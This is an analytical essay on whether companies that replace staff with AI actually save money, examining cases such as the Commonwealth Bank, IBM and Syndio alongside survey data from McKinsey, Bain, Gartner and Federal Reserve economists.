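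The case was a minor financial failure. The bank has not published its costs, but if each job cost A$100,000 a year (an invented figure), the cuts would have saved A$4.5m a year, or about A$375,000 in the month or so before the bank reversed them. Because the employees could stay in their roles, the bank avoided most recruiting and training costs. It had to pay for overtime and received a lot of bad publicity. It would have lost far more if it had discovered the mistake a year later, after the experienced staff had found other jobs.

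The union argued that the bank was using AI as a cover for cutting costs. It had some reason for suspicion. Information Age noted that the bank had earlier been hiring more than 100 software engineers in India, a few months after dismissing hundreds of workers in Australia. But the bank had installed a bot on the phone line where the 45 people worked, so the link between the technology and the jobs was closer than in many layoffs attributed to AI.

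### IBM

According to Gross, AI now handles about 94% of IBM's routine HR requests, and the company plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. These details suggest that IBM did not regret replacing people with AI, though it often appears in lists of companies that did. Information Age, for example, wrote that IBM had rehired staff after replacing much of its HR division.

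Those entry-level jobs are spread across IBM's American business units. On this evidence, IBM has not reversed its HR automation, even partly. A reversal would mean refilling the old HR jobs because the software couldn't do them. IBM could hire junior staff elsewhere in the company even if the HR system works well, and the money the system saves might help pay for them.

It is unknown whether the automation saved money. The 94% is a share of requests, which can be very different from a share of the work. The requests left for people often involve ethical questions or sensitive matters. Suppose an HR department receives 100 requests, of which 94 take five minutes each and six take an hour each. Automating all 94 removes just under eight of the nearly 14 hours of work, or 57%, and checking the AI's answers would reduce that saving. A company that cut 94% of its HR staff because of such a figure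 would soon need to rehire.

IBM's leaders said they were taking on more junior staff because companies that cut junior hiring too far will later be short of experienced people. Those companies would have to pay more to recruit them from elsewhere, perhaps five or ten years after counting the savings. The worked example leaves out this cost. A three-year calculation would mostly miss it, and no survey of layoffs from the past 12 months could detect it.

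### Syndio

Maria Colacurcio, chief executive of the American software company Syndio, wrote in Fortune in August 2026 that the company had eliminated a number of jobs that May as part of a redesign. It laid off a labour economist who had worked there for five years. He applied for a newly opened role in August, and Syndio hired him back.

Colacurcio presents this as a lesson about companies that reorganise around AI before they know which of their people they need. She doesn't say that AI took over the economist's work, or that Syndio tried to use it for that work and failed. Syndio was changing from a software and consultancy business into one built around AI, and it wanted different roles. AI was the reason for the strategy, so the link between AI and the staffing change is weaker than at the Commonwealth Bank.

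The reversal was also very limited. Only one worker is known to have returned, out of an unstated number laid off, and that was to a different job. If polled, Syndio's HR manager might reasonably count that as a refilled role or not. Colacurcio gives no figures for what the layoffs saved or what the rehiring cost, and she doesn't report any failure of service to customers.

She says that while Syndio was cutting some jobs, it gave employees it meant to keep more responsibility and a quota, assuming they would be glad to stay in a weak job market. Several of them resigned within a few months, and losing them may have been the more expensive part of what she describes.

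Shein reports that 34% of leaders in Orgvue's 2025 survey said employees had left voluntarily as a direct result of AI. The worked example leaves out such departures because it counts only the jobs that the company chose to cut. If ten other employees left and each cost $30,000 to replace, that would add $0.3m, as much as the example allows for a year of errors and lost custom. Careerminds' comparison of savings with the cost of bringing back eliminated roles would also miss this expense, because these employees' roles were never eliminated.

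### Which cases become news

The case of the Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs made news around the world because a large bank had publicly admitted a mistake. A union had pressed the bank for weeks, and the bank had to explain itself to Fair Work, Australia's workplace tribunal. Otherwise, it might have dropped the plan without saying so. By comparison, American employers announced 97,000 job cuts in May 2026 and attributed 40% of them to AI, as Colacurcio noted in Fortune. For nearly all of those roughly 39,000 jobs, there is no public record of what happened after the announcement.

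Selective reporting can make failure look common when it's rare. Suppose 1,000 companies replace staff with AI and 100 of them have to reverse the decision. If journalists report half of the reversals but only one in 50 of the replacements that last, readers will hear about 50 failures and 18 successes. Almost three-quarters of the cases they know of will be failures, although nine in ten replacements lasted. These numbers are invented, and the surveys of rehiring suggest that the real failure rate is far higher than one in ten.

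Coverage repeats the same few cases, which makes them seem more numerous. Information Age's article on the Commonwealth Bank cited Klarna and IBM as precedents, and Gross then listed the Commonwealth Bank and IBM together with Ford. Ford is reportedly rehiring hundreds of experienced engineers after automated systems struggled with quality problems. But Gross doesn't say that Ford had let those engineers go because of AI, so Ford doesn't belong among companies that replaced workers with AI and later reversed the decision.

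Companies with something to sell create a bias in the other direction. Klarna publicised its assistant's results as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and it told investors about lower costs and higher revenue per employee. A company with a failed chatbot and no union has good reason to keep quiet. If Forrester is right that most reversals will be quiet, many failures will never be publicly documented.

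Individual cases are much better evidence than surveys of how a replacement succeeds or fails. A survey about regret would have counted the Commonwealth Bank only as one more yes. News reports add that calls were rising, that the bot may have worked as intended, and that the bank discovered the problem within weeks, while it could still keep its staff. An employer could use these details to plan a replacement, but not to estimate its odds of success.

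## Savings and productivity across firms that use AI

A company's odds of saving money with AI are easier to judge from surveys of companies that use it, most of which haven't cut staff because of AI. If most of these companies save money, the losses in the Careerminds poll point to a problem with layoffs, but if most don't, the layoffs may matter less than the headlines suggested.

### What executives report

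Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for McKinsey in May and June 2026, and 37% credited AI with at least some of their organisation's operating profit. That share had barely changed in a year, even though the proportion of AI-using organisations that used it on a large scale had risen from 38% to 44%. Many of the other 63% had presumably seen no effect or couldn't tell, since operating profit depends on many things besides AI, so they weren't necessarily reporting losses.

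Respondents were similarly positive about costs in individual departments. Where organisations regularly used AI in service operations, 38% of respondents said it had lowered that department's costs over the past year. The share was 41% in supply chain management and 33% in both HR and software engineering. Most of these savings were 10% or less. A real saving of that size can be too small to notice in the company's overall results. If customer service makes up 5% of a company's costs and AI makes it 10% less expensive, total costs fall by only 0.5%, which a small pay rise would cancel out.

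The consulting firm Bain asked about savings directly in a 2026 survey of 951 companies. Nearly 40% of those that had measured their results reported savings of between 0% and 10%, while 37% of companies had been aiming for 11% to 20%. Bain presents this as a disappointment, and for many companies it was. But unless many of those that measured their results reported higher costs, around 60% of them must have saved more than 10%, which is a much better record than most headlines about AI suggest.

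That 60% figure has limitations. Bain's question covered automation in general, including older software that follows fixed rules. Companies that measure their results are probably better managed than those that don't. Bain also doesn't say what the savings are a percentage of, and 15% off the cost of processing invoices is worth far less than 15% off a company's total costs.

Bain attributes the missed targets to companies planning for more autonomy than they got. Only 7% ran fully autonomous agents, while 38% required a person to approve what the agents did. A plan that left out those people's time would have overstated the savings. Companies that met their targets were more likely to let agents work alone except in difficult cases (50%, compared with 38% of those that missed). That fits Bain's explanation, though managers also give more freedom to agents that already work well.

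The accounting and consulting firm PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries. According to TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026), 56% had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI. Up to 44% had therefore seen at least one of the two, but the share that saved money was probably smaller, since some will have had higher revenue without lower costs.

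### What Gartner's 3% means

*Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point* (Kelly, 2026), an ITPro article, covered a figure that Gartner published in October. Its headline said just 3% of companies had recorded cost savings with AI. Its summary made the narrower claim that 3% had achieved their "desired cost savings" through productivity gains.

*Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI* (Gibson, 2026), on the South African site IT-Online, has the fullest wording. It states that 97% of organisations are unable to achieve the savings they want "through productivity alone". TechSpot changed the meaning again by describing the other 3% as companies that exceeded their savings targets.

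If a company wants AI to cut its costs by 10% and manages 8%, it falls within Gartner's 97%, even though it has saved a good deal of money. A cut of exactly 10% meets Gartner's criterion but not TechSpot's. If 4% comes from productivity and 6% from cancelling contracts with outside suppliers, the company has met its target but not through productivity alone, so it probably counts as a failure too.

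It is also unclear how Gartner would classify a company that met its target through layoffs. If pay saved through layoffs doesn't count as a productivity saving, the 3% figure excludes the savings that the August headlines were about.

Gibson gives sample sizes for two other results in the same announcement, from surveys of 297 HR chiefs and 1,865 employees, but not for the 97%. CV Viverito, a Gartner analyst, concluded that "organisations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point". The 97% figure doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because a company can fall short of its target and still save money.

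*Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix* (Stoller, 2026) cites another 3% figure, published in November by the AI-Driven Enterprise (AIDE) Institute. The institute found that S&P 500 companies (500 of the largest listed American companies) reported a financial result, such as savings or new revenue, for only 3% of nearly 17,000 AI projects. This is a share of projects, whereas Gartner's figure is a share of organisations. It also depends on what companies choose to report, so a project that saved $5 million counts as having no financial result if the company never mentioned the money.

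One saving Stoller describes is at Domino's, which uses AI agents to track competitors' prices. The agents cost $20 to $30 a week, while the outside consultants who used to do the work cost thousands of dollars a month, according to Brainbase Labs, the company that runs the agents. If the figures are right, Domino's replaced people with AI at a small fraction of the cost. But the consultants weren't Domino's employees, so it presumably paid no severance, and a survey of layoffs would have missed the case.

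| Survey | Who answered | What counted as a gain | Share that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Any contribution to operating profit | 37% |
| PwC, January 2026 | 4,454 chief executives | Higher revenue or lower costs | Up to 44% |
| Bain, 2026 | Those of 951 companies that measured results | Savings above 10% from automation | About 60% at most |
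| Gartner, October 2026 | Not given | Desired savings through productivity alone | 3% |

The 26.7% share of Careerminds' respondents who came out ahead falls within this range, but so would almost any other figure. Because the questions differ so much, these surveys can't show that companies with AI-attributed layoffs did worse than other AI users. They do make it less surprising that most companies in the poll didn't save money, since many companies that kept their staff can't identify a financial gain either.

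### Jobs at companies that use AI

Most companies that use AI have not become smaller because of it. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Two-thirds reported little or no change, and 8% reported an increase. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered in both years, so a change in who took part doesn't explain the gap between expected and reported reductions.

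For the coming year, 39% expect reductions. If they are as far off as last year's respondents were, about 17% will report reductions in 2027. But AI tools have improved since 2025, so the gap may well be smaller this time.

De Lima, Johnston and Malin found similar results in a survey of companies around the world by S&P Global, a financial data firm. The share of companies that had reduced their workforce because of AI was 5 percentage points higher than the share that had increased it. Among large companies, the difference was 8 points. For the year ahead, more large companies expected to reduce their workforce because of AI than to increase it, while more small and medium-sized companies expected an increase than a reduction. These figures compare numbers of companies, so they don't show how many jobs were cut or added.

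The same report gives a reason to doubt that AI explains most recent job cuts. Of the 1,200 large companies in a global share index, 83% had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. The share of companies that blamed AI was far lower in every one of these surveys. In another S&P Global survey, only 24% of respondents said reducing headcount was a goal of their AI projects, while 64% said making processes more efficient was.

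Hale (2026), in *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)*, reported that employment at the most intensive adopters of AI rose by around 10% in the first two years of adoption. This counts against the idea that heavy AI use normally means employing fewer people, but it is less informative about cost. A company with 10% more employees has a bigger payroll, but if its sales rose by 20% over the same period, it employs about 8% fewer people for each dollar of sales.

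The increase may not be due to AI. A fast-growing company has more money to spend on new tools and more work to use them for, and it would probably have been hiring anyway. The fairest comparison would be with companies that were growing equally fast before adoption but then used little AI.

### Reported and implied productivity

Economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond and at Duke University found a way to check executives' answers against each other. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 senior financial executives in the United States near the end of 2025. They asked how much AI had changed output per worker at each company. They also asked how much it had changed revenue and employment, from which they could work out a second measure of productivity:

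Implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

If AI raises a company's revenue by 3% and its workforce by 1%, revenue per employee rises by about 2%. The implied gain for 2025 averaged 0.6%, much less than the gains executives reported directly.

| Average change attributed to AI in 2025 | Fewer than 500 employees | 500 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +0.54% | +1.04% |
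| Employment | −0.01% | −0.01% |
| Implied productivity (revenue minus employment) | +0.55% | +1.05% |
| Output per worker, as reported | +1.67% | +2.10% |
| Labour cost per worker | −0.06% | −0.03% |
| Operating costs other than labour | +0.16% | +0.03% |

So the reported gain was twice the implied one at large companies and three times the implied one at small ones. Summarizing the research in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) call the smaller figures "measured gains", but these come from the same executives as the larger ones, not from company accounts. The comparison therefore shows that executives' answers are inconsistent, but not which answer is closer to the truth. An executive who gives AI too much credit for revenue will inflate the implied gain as well.

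The averages are also less precise than their decimals suggest, because executives chose from ranges. The economists counted "1 to 5%" as its midpoint, 3%, and "little to no change" as zero. An average of 0.6% could therefore result from one executive in five choosing "1 to 5%" and the rest choosing "little to no change."

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap is mostly a delay. Employees may finish tasks faster long before the company sells more, and customers may get a better product that doesn't yet bring in more money. As evidence, they point out that the gains executives reported for 2025 are close to the implied gains for 2026. But the 2026 figures are forecasts, so they show only that executives expect revenue to catch up. Such expectations can be wrong. Respondents in McKinsey's survey had expected more than twice as many workforce reductions as they got.

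The simpler explanation is that people overestimate how much the tools help them. Both explanations could be true, and distinguishing between them will require figures for 2026 and 2027.

Ma cites an Atlanta Fed study in which about 90% of executives said AI had not yet raised productivity, but that figure probably comes from a different survey. If 90% of executives in this survey had reported no change and the rest had chosen the highest range, which the economists counted as 15%, the average gain would have been 1.5%. Small and large companies both reported higher average gains than that.

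The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to cost. In 2025, AI had hardly any effect on what the average company paid per worker or spent on other operations. Large companies expected somewhat larger effects in 2026, including 0.7% fewer employees and 0.3% lower non-labour operating costs.

These small effects are in line with how little the companies invest in AI. The median large company planned to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median small one $357. The company in the earlier worked example spent $10,000 a year on AI for each job it cut. Most companies in the survey were buying subscriptions for their staff, so their averages don't show what would happen if a company replaced 100 people.

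*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) measures productivity by revenue per employee from 2016 to 2025. Companies that had adopted more AI did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. The paper suggests that the gains may not have arrived yet, or that companies outside the technology industry may turn to AI because their employees are less productive to begin with. In the second case, AI could be helping those companies a lot and they would still look no more productive than their competitors.

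### Why more output need not lower costs

Software development has some of the largest measured gains from AI, and it shows why those gains don't automatically save money. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

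That is a substantial gain, and the steady reversal rate suggests it didn't come from careless work. Developers told to produce more may also have split their work into smaller changes, which would raise the count without adding much. Even if every change was as valuable as before, the company was paying for AI in addition to the same 802 people, so total spending rose while the cost of each change fell by nearly half.

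A company in that position can benefit financially by either selling the additional output or producing the old amount with fewer people. If it does neither, it has more or better software but higher costs.

An increase in one kind of work may not lead to a similar increase in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

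Suppose a manager has 100 developers and sees coding activity rise by 180%. By that measure, 36 developers could now do the work of 100, so the manager cuts 64 jobs. But if releases per developer have risen by only 30%, the company needs 77 developers to release as much software as before, so it has to rehire 41. The activity figures were accurate, but the manager measured the step that AI speeds up most and wrongly assumed that testing, reviewing and deciding what to build would speed up as much.

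AI can greatly shorten a task without making anyone's job unnecessary. Amazon's finance technology team uses AI to summarise changes in tax rules, which cut the time needed for each update by 92%, from 26 minutes to two, according to Bain. Staff accepted 80% of the summaries without changes. At a hypothetical 1,000 updates a year, the team would save 400 hours, or about a fifth of one full-time job.

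The company's gain then depends on how employees use the time AI frees up. In Gartner's survey of 1,865 employees, only 21% of that time went to more innovative work. Gibson doesn't report where the other 79% went. Some of it may have gone to ordinary work that needed doing, and some was probably lost in meetings or longer breaks.

This helps to explain the widest gap in McKinsey's results, where 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive but only 37% saw any effect on profit. Competition may also explain part of the gap. If every translation agency can produce a draft for a tenth of the old cost, customers will soon expect lower prices, and most of the saving will go to them.

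### Gains that executives miss or imagine

Executives have reasons to exaggerate the benefits of AI, since many of them approved the spending and investors want to hear that it's working. Ma and colleagues analysed how managers talked about AI in about 10,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. The tone was consistently optimistic, and it had no significant relationship with the companies' productivity.

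But executives can also miss real savings, such as people they never had to hire or software they never had to buy. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. A finance chief comparing this year's software bill with last year's might see no change and conclude that AI had saved nothing, when the bill would otherwise have gone up. (The company does have to maintain what it builds, so the saving is less than the purchase price.)

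Gains can also be missed if they are measured too early. In an S&P Global survey, respondents estimated that 46% of AI projects launched in the past year were on track for a positive return within 12 months, while 37% were already live and delivering value. Some of the others may still pay off, though people tend to be optimistic about projects they run.

Gartner found that roughly 11% of organisations did not know what their own function had spent on AI in 2025. Respondents without this information may report a success because the work got faster or a failure because the last project went badly.

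It is hard to say which error is larger overall. The comparison by Baslandze and colleagues suggests that executives exaggerate productivity, at least in the short run. But the surveys leave out savings from hires and purchases that never happened, and nobody seems to have measured how much those savings are worth.

### Layoffs and employees' attitudes to AI

Ma argues that AI layoffs are self-defeating because they turn the remaining employees against the technology. He and his colleagues analysed millions of employees' reviews of their employers on Glassdoor, along with thousands of financial reports and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs, covering American public companies over the past five years. The Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions* describes a related project in which Ma and Yuye Ding, a doctoral student, use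 similar sources to track employees' attitudes to AI. Ma doesn't oppose the technology, and told the Herald that "we cannot delay the AI adoption".

Ma reports that when companies announced layoffs due to AI, employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative. Separately, companies whose employees were more negative about AI tended to be less productive. Ma concludes that the layoffs lower productivity by worsening employees' attitudes toward AI, and that this offsets the efficiency gained from AI.

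The first step is fairly convincing. The change followed a specific event, and job security drew by far the most critical comments. It also makes sense that people would put less effort into learning a tool they expect to replace them. An employee who knows how to automate half of a job has good reason to keep quiet if the company dismissed three colleagues the month before.

The second step is weaker, because the causation could easily run the other way. At a company that is doing badly, employees worry about their jobs and complain about whatever management does, including its AI projects. A poor AI tool would both annoy the staff and slow them down. In either case, negative comments would accompany low productivity without causing it. People who write reviews may also be angrier than colleagues who don't.

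Ma's article doesn't give the size of either effect, so it can't show that the damage to morale outweighs the pay saved. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees at $80,000 each cuts 100 of them and saves $8 million a year before other costs. The remaining 900 cost $72 million a year. If lower morale makes them 2% less productive, the company loses work worth about $1.4 million, well below the $8 million saved. The loss in productivity would have to reach about 11% to cancel the whole saving. After other replacement costs, such as software and oversight, a much smaller loss would be enough.

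Part of the damage may also come from layoffs in general. Glassdoor's *Layoffs cast a long shadow* found that words related to anxiety appeared 67% more often in reviews in the first year after a layoff than before it, and 90% more often in the second. Glassdoor describes the research on layoffs and company performance as mixed, though studies typically find that layoffs don't improve it. If so, a company that blames AI for a layoff may get much the same result as one that blames weak sales. Because the rise in anxiety-related words continues into the second year, a poll covering only the past 12 months, like Careerminds', would miss some of the harm.

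### Separating the layoffs from the AI

A researcher would need to compare four groups of companies to measure the effect of the layoffs themselves. The invented numbers below show the change in profit as a percentage of revenue.

| | No layoffs | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Little use of AI | +1% | −1% |
| Heavy use of AI | +4% | +1% |

In this example, AI adds 3 points at companies that keep their staff, and layoffs subtract 2 points at companies that use little AI. Companies that do both end up with +1%, the same as if they had done neither, because the layoffs cancel the gain from AI. Looking only at these companies would therefore make AI seem useless. Layoffs subtract 3 points at these companies instead of 2, so cutting staff does slightly more damage where the company also relies on AI.

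Careerminds' cost result covers roughly the bottom right of the table. Gartner's survey of 350 executives comes closer because it covers the whole bottom row, but it measured the return on the technology, not the layoffs. The S&P 500 paper compares companies by how much AI they use but doesn't separate those that made layoffs. Glassdoor's figures cover layoffs for any reason.

Baslandze and colleagues looked at why companies invested in AI. Companies that rated product development as a very important reason had implied productivity gains in 2025 that were 0.8 points higher than those at other companies. The difference was the same for companies that wanted to reach or serve customers better. For those that wanted to reduce labour costs, it was only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

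The result for companies that wanted to cut labour costs is too imprecise to show that cost cutting doesn't work, though it is often read that way. With 356 companies in the comparison, the true difference for this group could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to +1.0 points, so it might be as large as the one for product development. A company that wanted to cut labour costs also didn't necessarily lay anyone off. The economists measured revenue per employee, which leaves out savings from lower pay or cheaper suppliers. They note that cutting labour costs mattered somewhat more at large companies, which are also the ones that expect to reduce their staff.

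McKinsey's findings on its most successful respondents are consistent with the result on product development. About 80% of both these respondents and the rest were using AI for efficiency. The successful ones differed in that most also used it to pursue growth or new products, and nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. However, this group had only 92 respondents, and successful companies may simply have more money for ambitious projects.

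None of these studies separates the effect of AI-attributed layoffs from the effect of using AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), a study by the spending-management company Ramp of whether companies are substituting AI for labour, noted in January that there was still "limited evidence" on how business spending on AI interacts with the workforce. Even data on all four groups wouldn't isolate the effect of the layoffs, because companies choose whether to cut staff, and those that do may already be in trouble.

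A large employer could run a better test by giving the same AI system to 20 of its call centres that are similar, then randomly choosing ten to lay off staff while the other ten shrink only as people leave. After two years, it would compare the two groups' total costs, including severance, software and rehiring, as well as how many customers they served and how many of those customers came back.
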